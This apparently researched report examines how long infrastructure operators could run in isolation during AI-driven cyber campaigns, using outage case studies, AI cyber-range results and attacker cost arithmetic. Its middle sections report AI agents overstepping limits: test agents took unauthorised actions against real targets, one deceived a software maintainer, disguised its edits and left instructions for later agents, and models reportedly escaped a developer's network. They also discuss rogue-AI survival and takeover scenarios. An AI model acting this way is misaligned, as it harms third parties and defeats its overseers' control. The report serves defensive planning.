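None of the agencies' lists of isolation risks includes staff fatigue, though it may limit how long many services can run. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Suppose a regional water company normally runs ten pumping stations from one control room with one person on duty. If each station needs an operator on site during isolation, the company needs 42 people. If it has only 20 trained operators, each would have to work 84 hours a week. They might manage that for a week or two, but hardly for three months. The company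 could train office staff and recall retired operators, but it would have to do so before the crisis.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Preparing for the long haul* (2022), written during the first months of the war in Ukraine, that long periods of pressure on security teams raise the risk of burnout, unsafe behaviour and errors. Pump operators working double shifts presumably make more mistakes too. A mistake such as connecting an isolated system to a phone hotspot could end the isolation.

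Isolated operators still need physical supplies. A water plant, for example, needs chlorine and diesel, and it will compete for them, and for specialists, with every other isolated operator in the region. The agencies therefore advise companies to check that their contracts promise them priority, but this helps one company at the expense of another. If a supplier has promised priority to 20 water plants and has enough tankers for eight, it cannot keep 12 of those promises, and a plant cannot tell from its own contract whether it will be supplied.

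### How long organisations have managed

The most encouraging example is the attack on Ukrainian electricity companies on 23 December 2015. About 230,000 customers lost power, and engineers restored it within hours by driving to substations and closing the breakers by hand. More than two months later, the control centres had not fully recovered and staff were still operating breakers manually, but customers had electricity during that time. This shows that a service can run by hand for much of Australia's three months. But the Ukrainian companies had older equipment with working manual controls and crews who knew how to use them. iTnews notes that the engineers were improvising, whereas the Australian agency wants operators to rehearse. Even with a rehearsed plan, a newer network might be harder to run by hand.

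Ireland's health service, the HSE, fared much worse when a ransomware attack led it to shut down all its IT systems nationwide on 14 May 2021. The attack affected more than 80% of its IT, and 31 of its 54 acute hospitals cancelled services ranging from surgery to radiotherapy, according to The Stack, a technology news site. In some areas, appointments fell by 80%. Recovery took 130 days, compared with an average of 70 for such incidents, according to *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), a report by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General.

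That is almost six weeks beyond the three-month target, even though the HSE did not face continuing attacks and the gang handed over a decryption key six days after the shutdown. Staff still had to unlock, clean and check systems across thousands of sites, and they had no documented plan for recovering from ransomware on that scale. PwC's independent review, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE*, found that the effects were far greater and lasted far longer than the HSE had first expected. *A resilient workforce*, a study of how staff coped, notes that they were also dealing with the COVID-19 pandemic.

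The HSE is an imperfect test of the Australian plan because it had to switch off its vital systems along with everything else, whereas an operator following the plan would keep them running behind a closed boundary. That could make a large difference in radiotherapy. Irish radiotherapy departments had replaced paper with electronic records and large sets of digital images, so staff could not simply go back to writing treatment plans by hand. *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* describes the country's private hospitals as of major importance during and after the attack.

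Other hospitals have also relied on their neighbours. *When all computers shut down* describes an attack on Hillel Yaffe Medical Center, an Israeli general hospital, in October 2021. The hospital stopped all procedures that were not life-saving, and staff wrote medical orders and reported blood tests on paper. Where possible, ambulance crews took patients with mild and moderate injuries elsewhere. This protected the hospital's own patients but gave other emergency departments more work. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* found signs of similar strain at hospitals near one that attackers had hit. If a campaign disabled every hospital in a region, ambulances would have nowhere in the region to take patients, and staff would have to treat a full load of patients using paper records.

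Substitutes also helped after the attack on Change Healthcare, a company that passes insurance claims between American doctors, pharmacies and insurers. Its owner, UnitedHealth, disconnected Change's systems on 21 February 2024. Many customers moved to competing companies, and UnitedHealth lent billions of dollars to clinics that were waiting for payment. The loans worked because UnitedHealth was rich and the banking system was still running. By late April Change's payment processing had returned to about 86% of normal, but its main claims service did not return fully until November. In a survey by the American Hospital Association, 74% of hospitals reported a direct effect on patient care, including delays in getting treatment authorised.

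After a cyberattack, the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover shut down its systems at the start of September 2025 and built no cars for about five weeks. It restarted in stages from 8 October and reached normal output in mid-November. The stoppage cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion, much of it at suppliers and dealers.

Asahi, the Japanese brewer, lost its ordering and delivery systems to ransomware on 29 September. All six of its Japanese breweries were working again within days, because the attack had not stopped the brewing equipment. Getting the beer to shops was harder, and staff took orders by phone and fax. October sales were still more than 90% of their usual level for beer, but only about 60% for soft drinks. Electronic ordering returned in December, after about two months.

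How much coordination the work needs may explain the difference. A brewery makes a few products in large batches and sells many of them to wholesalers, so a clerk with a fax machine can handle a fair share of the orders. A car factory needs thousands of different parts to arrive in the right order, which is very hard to organise on paper. Digital Watch's *UK government urges firms to keep paper backups for cyberattack recovery* reported that in autumn 2025 the British government urged company leaders to keep paper plans for operating after a cyberattack. For a carmaker, a paper plan would mostly help with telling people what has happened and restarting safely.

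The industrial security company Dragos reports in *OT Cybersecurity Lessons Learned from the Frontlines* that most of the cases it handled in 2025 caused an outage of at least a week, and that the longest recovery took about three weeks. A utility that could run in isolation for three months would have outlasted all of these outages. But the cases come from one company's clients, who had specialists to help them. Recoveries would take longer if hundreds of utilities called Dragos in the same week.

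### Why many operators are not ready

An operator cannot disconnect from suppliers it doesn't know about. "Most operators can't" list the outside companies they depend on, according to James Winebrenner in CSO Online's *CISA pushes critical infrastructure operators to prepare to work in isolation* (2026). Winebrenner runs Elisity, which sells network security, so he benefits if the problem looks large. But an operator could easily lose track. A plant may buy a pump from one company, with software from a second that checks its licence on a third company's server. The plant's manager may never have heard of the third company. Crowell & Moring note that some recovery procedures also need a licensing server, so a forgotten dependency could stop both the isolated plant and the attempt to rebuild it.

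Attacks on American water systems suggest that many operators have not taken simpler precautions either. By October 2026 attackers had hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states. Greig (2026) reports in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* that much of the affected equipment should never have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and was not separated from other parts of the network. A utility with equipment like this has to identify its network connections before it can plan to disconnect them.

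Money is another obstacle, as companies would need a lot of standby equipment and many would not pay for it, Richard Forno, a cybersecurity academic, told CSO Online. The Australian and American guidance is not binding, and the Australian agency has no power to enforce its own. CISA can offer assessments, but it lost about 1,000 employees, a third of its staff, before launching the programme. It has since received approval to hire 329.

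Isolation may also come too late. Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security company Xage, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* that attackers often get in through trusted connections or stolen passwords well before a crisis begins. The agencies accept this, so they pair isolation with a rebuild. Disconnecting still makes it much harder for attackers to send new commands or adapt to what defenders do.

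The agencies tell operators who feel overwhelmed that they can start small. The joint advice describes separation as a process of "incremental gains", in which each step leaves attackers with fewer ways in, although complete isolation of vital systems must remain the goal. Completing its first four steps would also produce the missing list of dependencies. Hutchison told iTnews that the Australian agency published the advice early enough for companies to include the cost in multi-year investment plans.

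The reply is convincing about security but weaker about endurance. If a water plant removes nine of its ten outside connections, attackers have one way in instead of ten, which is an improvement even if the plant never removes the tenth. But if the pumps cannot run without that connection, the plant still stops when it disconnects. It can run in isolation for weeks or months only after staff replace the tenth connection.

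## How long could an AI keep a cyber campaign going?

Three months of isolation is long enough only if the defenders evict the attackers, or the attackers give up, within that time. Nobody has measured how long an AI system could keep disrupting a service while people worked to stop it. Human hackers have kept hidden access to American infrastructure for at least five years, but staying hidden is much easier than keeping a water supply shut off. AI agents have worked for days without human help, and in November 2026 one model typically broke into a well-protected simulated network for less than $200. Attackers could therefore afford a campaign of several months, but it is much less clear that the campaign would keep succeeding.

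### Holding access and keeping a service down

The five-year figure refers to Volt Typhoon, the group that US agencies link to the Chinese state. Staying hidden that long takes work. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, the group studies each organisation before breaking in, adapts its methods to what it finds, and keeps devoting resources to maintaining its access afterwards. Companies change passwords and replace old computers, so an intruder who didn't maintain their access would eventually lose it.

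An intruder who disrupts nothing can stay in a network for years because they give nobody a reason to look. If the intruder stops a pump, the operators notice within minutes, send someone to start it by hand and begin searching the network. After the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity companies, customers had power again within hours.

None of Volt Typhoon's known activity has been disruptive. OODA Loop, a security news site, reported in 2024 that the activity exposed by then amounted to espionage, although John Hultquist of the security company Mandiant thought the group's interest in operational technology pointed to plans for major shutdowns. Digital Watch's *Intelligence advisory* reports the US agencies' view that the choice of targets did not look like ordinary spying and that the group wanted a route to the equipment itself. These accounts are compatible, because spying on a plant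 and preparing to sabotage it look much the same until the sabotage begins. Five years of this activity is therefore good evidence of how long a patient group can wait before a campaign, but almost no evidence of how long it could keep a service down.

Having several footholds could still make a campaign longer. Suppose a group has hidden access to 12 water companies and disrupts one each week. Even if every company recovers in two days, the campaign lasts 12 weeks unless defenders learn enough from the early attacks to find the remaining footholds.

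### AI in real attacks

The best-known AI-run operation so far was also espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company found and disrupted a group that was using its AI model, Claude, to break into organisations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, which had about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into several of them, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here*.

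Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the attack independently, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*. People did the rest, so Axios overstated the automation when it called the attack "fully automated". If those percentages are roughly shares of working time, a team of five could do the work of 25 to 50 people. In a long campaign, that would let a small team keep many operations going without hiring. But the spies did not try to shut anything down, and they depended on Anthropic, which could cut them off once it noticed.

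In August 2026, the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, an advisory on the machines that a disruptive campaign would need to reach. The agencies wrote that the unidentified attackers were probably carrying out "persistent reconnaissance", learning about particular sites and refining their tools to disrupt those sites later. Energy, water, food and manufacturing were among the main targets. The agencies judged that AI had dramatically cut the expertise and time needed to write working attack tools for industrial equipment, and that it helped attackers adapt to defensive measures.

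The agencies warned about preparation for an attack and did not report a long outage. Brian Proctor, an industrial security expert whom Greig interviewed, called the activity "the first half of an effects operation" and said the second half takes little effort once the first is done. That may be true of a single strike, but a second strike on the same plant would be harder because its operators would know that someone had reached the controllers.

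In early August, dozens of American water utilities reported intrusions that officials suspected were by Iranian hackers, and by October the total had reached the hundreds. This shows that attackers can keep working through a poorly protected sector for at least two months, but officials have not said how much of the work AI did. Some of the October total may also be older intrusions that utilities found late.

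In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) noted that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that attacks had not risen to match. At the start of November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

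Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency also said AI was making attackers faster and more persistent at lower cost. It described tools that search exhaustively for a way in and learn immediately from their failures. Persistence here means that an agent keeps trying to get in, and good basic security would have blocked most of the routes these tools tried. The agency found the tools noisy and easy to detect, but warned that future versions might be stealthier.

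The NCSC's November announcement, *Cyber chief*, forecast AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years. Switzerland has already confirmed such attacks, so the forecast may prove cautious.

### Tests on simulated networks

The most precise figures come from cyber ranges, simulated networks for testing attack and defence skills. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has built several. In one, called The Last Ones, a model must complete a 32-step attack on a small company's network. The attack typically takes human professionals about 20 hours, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*.

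In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the same model finished it in six of ten attempts in May. The model also completed Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

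If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and the model had one try at each, it would need to succeed at about 98.4% of steps to finish six runs in ten. The equivalent figure for Cooling Tower is about 84%, so its steps were probably much harder. At 98.4% per step, a campaign ten times as long as The Last Ones would succeed only 0.6% of the time. A real agent can retry failed steps, so its chances would be better than this, but in a long campaign they would depend heavily on how well it recovers from mistakes.

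Both ranges were easier than a well-run company's network. AISI wrote that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. The tests also started with the attacker already inside the network, so they left out the first part of a real attack.

AISI's next range, Zero Energy, was harder. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research networks. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberate weak route for the model to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). To pass, a model had to gain administrator control of the research network.

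Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, passed every time they completed a run.

| Range | Results published | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
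| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. News headlines focused on that run, but the median is more useful for planning a defense because it describes an ordinary attempt. Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months it took to build the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares making a test with passing it, and does not show how much faster the model is than a human attacker.

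GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range the first time AISI used it. AISI had expected it to stay difficult for much longer, its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a post quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off their safeguards, the training and filters that normally limit a model's help with hacking, so the public could not have repeated the test with the version OpenAI sells. The simulated network ran automated protection, but no security team watched it or responded. The network's software lacked the most recent patches, and one built-in Windows protection was off for technical reasons. The network had no cloud services or real users and was smaller than most companies' systems, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search.

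AISI also made a set-up mistake that let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. The models had no passwords, but in effect they started with a foothold. This makes the result less worrying for a company that believes nobody is inside its network. The mistake matters less for infrastructure, because US agencies already tell operators to assume that attackers may have a foothold.

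The lack of a security team in the test matters more. GPT-6.2 Astra typically had 15 hours to work undisturbed, and a team that noticed it after six hours could have disconnected the machines it was using. The model also only had to take control once. As Thesis9 notes, the test did not cover whether the model could avoid detection, keep its access or do damage on a live network, and a campaign would need all of these. AISI nevertheless calls the result a minimum for what the models can do, because better tools, a larger budget or human guidance might improve it.

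### Three days on the live internet

During AISI's own testing, agents also acted against real targets for several days. In July 2026 the institute was comparing two ranges, using 122 runs across seven models with access to the open internet. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. They found that agents in ten of the runs had taken a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations since 25 July, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

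Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and most of them came from one agent pursuing a single plan. The agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving the volunteer who maintained it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Staff stopped every run within about an hour of the alert.

One agent kept going after its first setback. When people publicly challenged its code, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. Another agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. A campaign could therefore continue after any one agent stops, if the next can continue its work.

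The agents' activity ran for up to three days before anyone noticed, even at an institute that specialises in dangerous AI behaviour, because staff had no system for watching the tests as they ran. A small water company with one IT manager might take longer to notice something similar. Because people switched the agents off, the incident doesn't show how long they could have kept going.

AISI could not tell how far the agents in the incident believed they were in a fictional exercise. In some runs, faulty instructions led an agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, but other agents broke the rules even with correct instructions. The agents were trying to pass a test, and none of them set out to cut off a service.

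Other developers had similar problems that summer. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. GPT-6 Astra is also better than those models at breaking into systems.

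### How well the counter-evidence has aged

Half a year before the Zero Energy results, *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found AI agents much less dependable. The researchers, from Fudan University, built a public test using 15 real web applications, which contained 110 security flaws, and eight simulated company networks, which contained 156 machines. They gave six AI systems the same instructions and budgets. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 working through its Codex coding tool, solved 16.1% of the tasks for breaking into an application and 31.7% of those for spreading through a network from a foothold. Detailed hints raised these figures to 33.0% and 46.3%.

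The agents often missed ways in, and the same agent could do well in one run and badly in the next. They struggled to complete attacks that needed many linked steps. On defended networks, they set off honeypots (decoys planted to catch intruders) and left other warning signs. Liu and colleagues concluded that the systems of the time could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish.

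Later models have largely overcome the inconsistency, at least on networks like Zero Energy, where GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. They have also become better at long attacks, though less dramatically. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, includes exercises in which a model has to plan a whole attack, adapt and recover from failures. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate set of challenges involving real software and hardware, neither model solved any in the hardest category. These tests differ from the Fudan one, so the comparison is indirect.

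The finding about honeypots and warning signs has held up better. Zero Energy had nobody to respond to alarms, so setting one off had no consequences for a model. In November, British officials still described the AI tools that criminals use as noisy. An attacker who wants to keep a water plant from running for three months has to stay, or keep coming back, after the alarms have gone off, whereas one who wants to steal a file may be gone before anyone reacts.

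A study by Frenos suggests that AI is rapidly getting better at attacking industrial systems, but it calls for more caution because Frenos sells security testing for such systems and benefits when utilities worry about them. Its chief executive is Brian Proctor, who called the second half of an attack cheap. The company tested ten models on planning attacks against systems such as the software that monitors water treatment. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that three of the models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that the researchers also considered among the most advanced succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts.

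Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot check the figures or tell which models an attacker could obtain. The models also wrote plans without carrying them out. A plan for shutting down a treatment plant can look sound but fail because someone replaced a controller last year. Cooling Tower is better evidence about industrial systems because the model had to carry out the attack, although it was a simulation and the model succeeded in three of ten runs.

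### The price of trying again

An attacker can afford to fail many times because each attempt costs little. GPT-6.2 Astra costs about $11 an hour ($168 for 15.4 hours). Running it continuously for 90 days, the length of Australia's isolation target, would cost about $23,500 and allow 140 attempts of median length, one after another.

The formula for the risk from infected USB drives, P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, works here too. The variable p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and P is the chance that at least one of n attempts does.

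Suppose a well-defended water company stops 99 out of 100 attempts to break in. The chance that at least one of 140 attempts succeeds is about 76%. If the company stops 999 out of 1,000, the chance falls to 13%, but an attacker can raise it to 75% by running ten copies of the model at once for about $235,000. Ten copies would get into the company that stops 99 in 100 about 14 times in 90 days, or once every six or seven days. Most of the outages that Dragos handled in 2025 lasted at least a week. If every break-in caused an outage that long, the next break-in would often come before engineers had repaired the damage from the last.

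These probabilities are invented, and the assumption that attempts are independent is doubtful. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time. Those results suggest that success depended more on whether a model was able to find a way through that network than on chance. If an operator has closed every opening a model can find, that model will keep failing however many times it tries.

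An attacker can get around this by spreading attempts over many targets. Imagine 100 water plants, of which 80 have no opening the model can find and 20 have one that it finds in a tenth of its attempts. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts on one plant chosen at random has about a 20% chance of getting in. Ten attempts on each plant would get the attacker into about 13 of them. Either approach costs $168,000. Cheap attempts are therefore most useful to an attacker who doesn't mind which plant fails. The campaign can continue across a region for months even if no single plant is down for more than a few days.

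Time also helps an attacker whose model cannot yet find an opening. According to Help Net Security, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts, was doubling every 4.7 months. Newer models have since beaten that trend. At the February rate, the length would grow by a factor of 2^(3/4.7), or about 1.56, during a three-month isolation, so an operator would face a more capable attacker when it reconnected than when it disconnected.

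The $168 price comes from a test with safeguards off, and most attackers cannot buy that version of the model. They can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, or buy access from illegal resellers. In 2025 tests, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best models. AISI later found that the gap had narrowed, but it made that comparison before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 surpassed the previous best models. If the gap is still six to ten months, attackers could have a freely available model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra sometime in 2027.

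Even failed attempts may do some harm. Sabin notes that industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected traffic and commands, so an attempt that never gains control could still interrupt a service. An office network would usually handle the same traffic without trouble. A long series of failed attacks could therefore harm a utility, unless it had already disconnected the equipment.

### Months against defenders who respond

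GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 42.6 hours, about 2% of a 90-day campaign, and the July incident lasted about 3% of one. Neither required an agent to hold on to anything it had gained, because the run ended when the model finished its task and the incident ended when staff switched the agents off. No published test has followed an AI system for months while it tried to keep a service down and defenders tried to restore it.

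Keeping a service down may be quite different from breaking into a network. A break-in is a search, and the agent can stop as soon as it finds a way through. To keep a town's water off for three months, it would have to notice when engineers restarted the pumps, get back in after they had rebuilt the controllers, and keep doing this as the engineers learned more about it each time. If the operators had isolated the plant, the agent might have no way to send a command. The two waves of freezer attacks in Europe are closer to this kind of repeated disruption, but nobody has shown that AI ran them.

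Utilities also have no more evidence that an attack would end by itself after two or three weeks than that it would last a year. Nothing in the test results suggests that an agent becomes less capable after a week, and Harry Thomas, Frenos's co-founder, told Sabin that "AI doesn't have the problem with patience". He has a product to sell, but agents don't need sleep, unlike the operators turning valves by hand.

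AISI plans to split the next version of Zero Energy into two tests, one starting outside the network and one from an existing foothold. That will separate the difficulty of breaking in from the difficulty of moving around inside. A test of persistence would also need to run for weeks, with a defending team that could disconnect machines, rebuild them and restore the service while the model tried to stop them. Running the model for 90 days would cost about $23,500, while keeping one defender on duty for the same 2,160 hours would cost about $130,000, assuming $60 an hour.

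## What could exhaust or stop the attacker?

An attacker has reserves too. A campaign needs unpatched flaws, footholds, accounts or money, computing power and working networks, and it may stall if any one of them runs out. The sum for days of cover works here with two additions, because defenders remove some of the stock and the attacker adds to it. If an attacker starts with S footholds, uses up u of them a week, loses r a week to defenders and gains g new ones, the stock lasts

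T = S ÷ (u + r − g) weeks.

Suppose the attacker starts with 40 footholds and each week uses up two, loses three to defenders and gains one. The footholds last ten weeks. If AI agents raise the weekly gain to five, the attacker never runs out.

### Unpatched flaws

Attackers can't use a flaw against a system once its operator has patched it. But in 2026 AI made flaws much easier to find, and people have not kept up with fixing them. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws disclosed during the year passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had found.

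Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, it had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97 (quoted in Openwall, 2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of patches for 629 (Anthropic, 2026). Between those dates, maintainers received about 149 reports a week and patched about 23. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the remaining 4,458, even if no more arrived.

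VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, gives a more pessimistic count of 217 fixes against 37,966 findings in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 leaves out fixes that maintainers released without Anthropic marking the finding as fixed. Most of the 37,966 findings had never reached a maintainer. The fairer measure of how fast maintainers work is 629 out of 5,087, or about one in eight.

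The backlog overstates how many flaws attackers can use. Some reports are wrong. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed only six, all of low severity. Attackers also have to find the remaining flaws themselves and turn them into working attacks. Of 442 published flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic, it knew of only two that attackers had used.

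AI models can find possible software flaws faster than people can check them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's models had found more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which staff had checked about 6,000. Open-source projects can now ask for unchecked reports, which arrive sooner but leave the checking to the maintainers.

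Some defenders are releasing updates faster. Canonical, which produces the Ubuntu operating system, has moved to a two-week update cycle because AI finds so many bugs, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). But rushed patches can cause failures. Hendrix and Faler suggest that they caused the November outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator. A bad patch that stops a water plant's pumps would harm the town as much as an attack that did the same.

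Work on a patch can also show attackers where the flaw is. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can build a working attack from public clues, so keeping the details secret until the patch is ready gives less protection than it used to. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that attackers took about two months on average to exploit a disclosed flaw in 2018–19 and five days in 2023. Five days is shorter than Ubuntu's new cycle, although software makers can usually release urgent fixes sooner.

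Raieste and colleagues, a group of Estonian officials and security experts, add that the problem is worst for equipment that is easy to attack and slow to patch, such as industrial controllers. Browsers and phones are the opposite, so an attacker might run out of ways into a browser while still having years of ways into a pumping station. Isolating pumps protects them better than patching does, because it blocks a remote attacker whether or not anyone has found the flaw.

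### Footholds, accounts and money

Attackers have taken a long time to build footholds in infrastructure. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches courses on AI safety, says that attackers prepared inside Ukraine's electricity network for more than six months before a 30-minute strike. It says that Triton, malicious code aimed at industrial safety systems, took two years of work. Disrupting a service usually reveals the attacker's foothold, so a group with few footholds can carry out few strikes.

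AI could greatly shorten the preparation. On AISI's hardest range, a model typically needed about 15 hours to take over a network. Learning how a particular plant's valves and pumps behave may take longer, and the agent risks detection the whole time.

Defenders can also remove many footholds at once if an intruder has used the same tool everywhere, because the first victim to find it can tell the others what to look for. Agents can make this harder by varying their tools. BlueDot Impact describes ransomware, built by researchers at New York University, that uses open-weight models to produce a different attack each time for about $0.70.

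Running GPT-6.2 Astra for 90 days costs about $23,500, so lack of money is unlikely to stop a campaign, and weaker models are much cheaper. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long attempt on a cyber range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheaper model got less far. A successful campaign can also pay for itself. Colonial Pipeline paid its attackers $4.4 million, enough to run 187 copies of GPT-6.2 Astra for 90 days. US authorities later seized part of the ransom, but even 1% of it would have covered one copy for that long.

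Accounts are easier to take away, since a provider can close one as soon as it recognises an attack. But the attacker can then open another under a stolen identity or buy access from a reseller. There seem to be no public figures on how quickly banned attackers return, so it is hard to say whether providers close accounts faster than attackers replace them.

### Would the attack cut off its own power?

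An AI needs electricity to run and a network to reach its targets. A large enough attack could therefore limit itself, because an AI that blacks out a region may also shut down its own data centre and the exchanges that carry its commands.

Backup fuel gives a rough idea of how long data centres could keep running in a blackout. They commonly keep one to three days of diesel on site, although operators rarely publish exact figures. That is longer than the eight hours of backup that American regulators once wanted at mobile masts, but shorter than many of the reserves the attack would drain. If a blackout stopped all deliveries, a data centre with 48 hours of diesel would shut down two days before a hospital with 96 hours, and five days before a Swedish family with a week of food ran out.

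However, an AI doesn't need a whole data centre. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). If each parameter takes half a byte, the model occupies 1.4 terabytes and would just fit on one server with eight chips of 192 gigabytes each. Such a server draws roughly 14 kilowatts, so a diesel generator would burn about 100 litres a day to run it. A 1,000-litre tank would last ten days, or a little less with cooling. The server would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but a state could easily buy one, and a criminal gang could rent one.

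The attacker's computers can also be outside the area it blacks out. An AI running in Oregon could cut power to part of Belgium without losing its own. If the blackout did reach its data centre, the AI might be able to keep running on gas turbines at the site, which some data centres built for AI have, until the gas stopped. That could happen soon if the pipeline's compressors run on electricity from the same grid.

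The network is harder for the attacker to do without, because the AI needs a working connection to the target wherever it runs. Once the town's telephone exchange runs out of battery power and fuel, an AI abroad can no longer send commands to the water plant or see whether the last one worked. Engineers could then repair the plant without interference, but they would have to work in a blackout and remove the intruder before the network came back.

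Attackers can prepare for losing their connection by leaving behind code that acts without one, which Australian guidance already tells operators to expect. But such code can't adapt as a connected agent can, a complete rebuild removes it, and the attacker can't plant more until the connection returns.

The argument that an attack would limit itself therefore applies best to a worldwide attack that takes down power and networks everywhere. Today's AI systems depend on people to deliver diesel and mend cooling pumps. In a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) had to assume an AI that could survive without human maintainers in order to describe a threat to humanity as a whole. The argument gives a single region little reassurance. An attacker could also leave power and networks running and disable fuel ordering or food deliveries,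 which would drain the town's reserves without harming the AI.

### Closing accounts and seizing servers

If the AI runs on its developer's computers, the developer can switch it off, much as AISI's staff stopped their test agents in July. OpenAI was in a similar position when its models attacked Hugging Face, because they were still running on its hardware. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) says the models reportedly escaped through an unknown flaw, then moved through OpenAI's research network until they found a machine with an internet connection.

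The victims first have to work out whose model is behind the attack, and each day this takes uses up another day of hospitals' diesel reserves. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants played senior US security officials advising the president. Proper attribution emerged as a key need for shaping the international response.

Seizing servers takes longer because it needs police, a court order and often another government. Raieste and colleagues note that attackers keep their infrastructure in countries outside the relevant legal-assistance treaties, and that takedowns work only when several states act together. The attacker can also copy a 1.4-terabyte model to another server in about three hours over a one-gigabit connection, so the campaign may continue from there after police seize the first server.

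Attackers are hardest to stop when they use downloadable models. AISI explains that once a developer releases a model's weights, it permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. People can keep copies on private machines and remove the safeguards.

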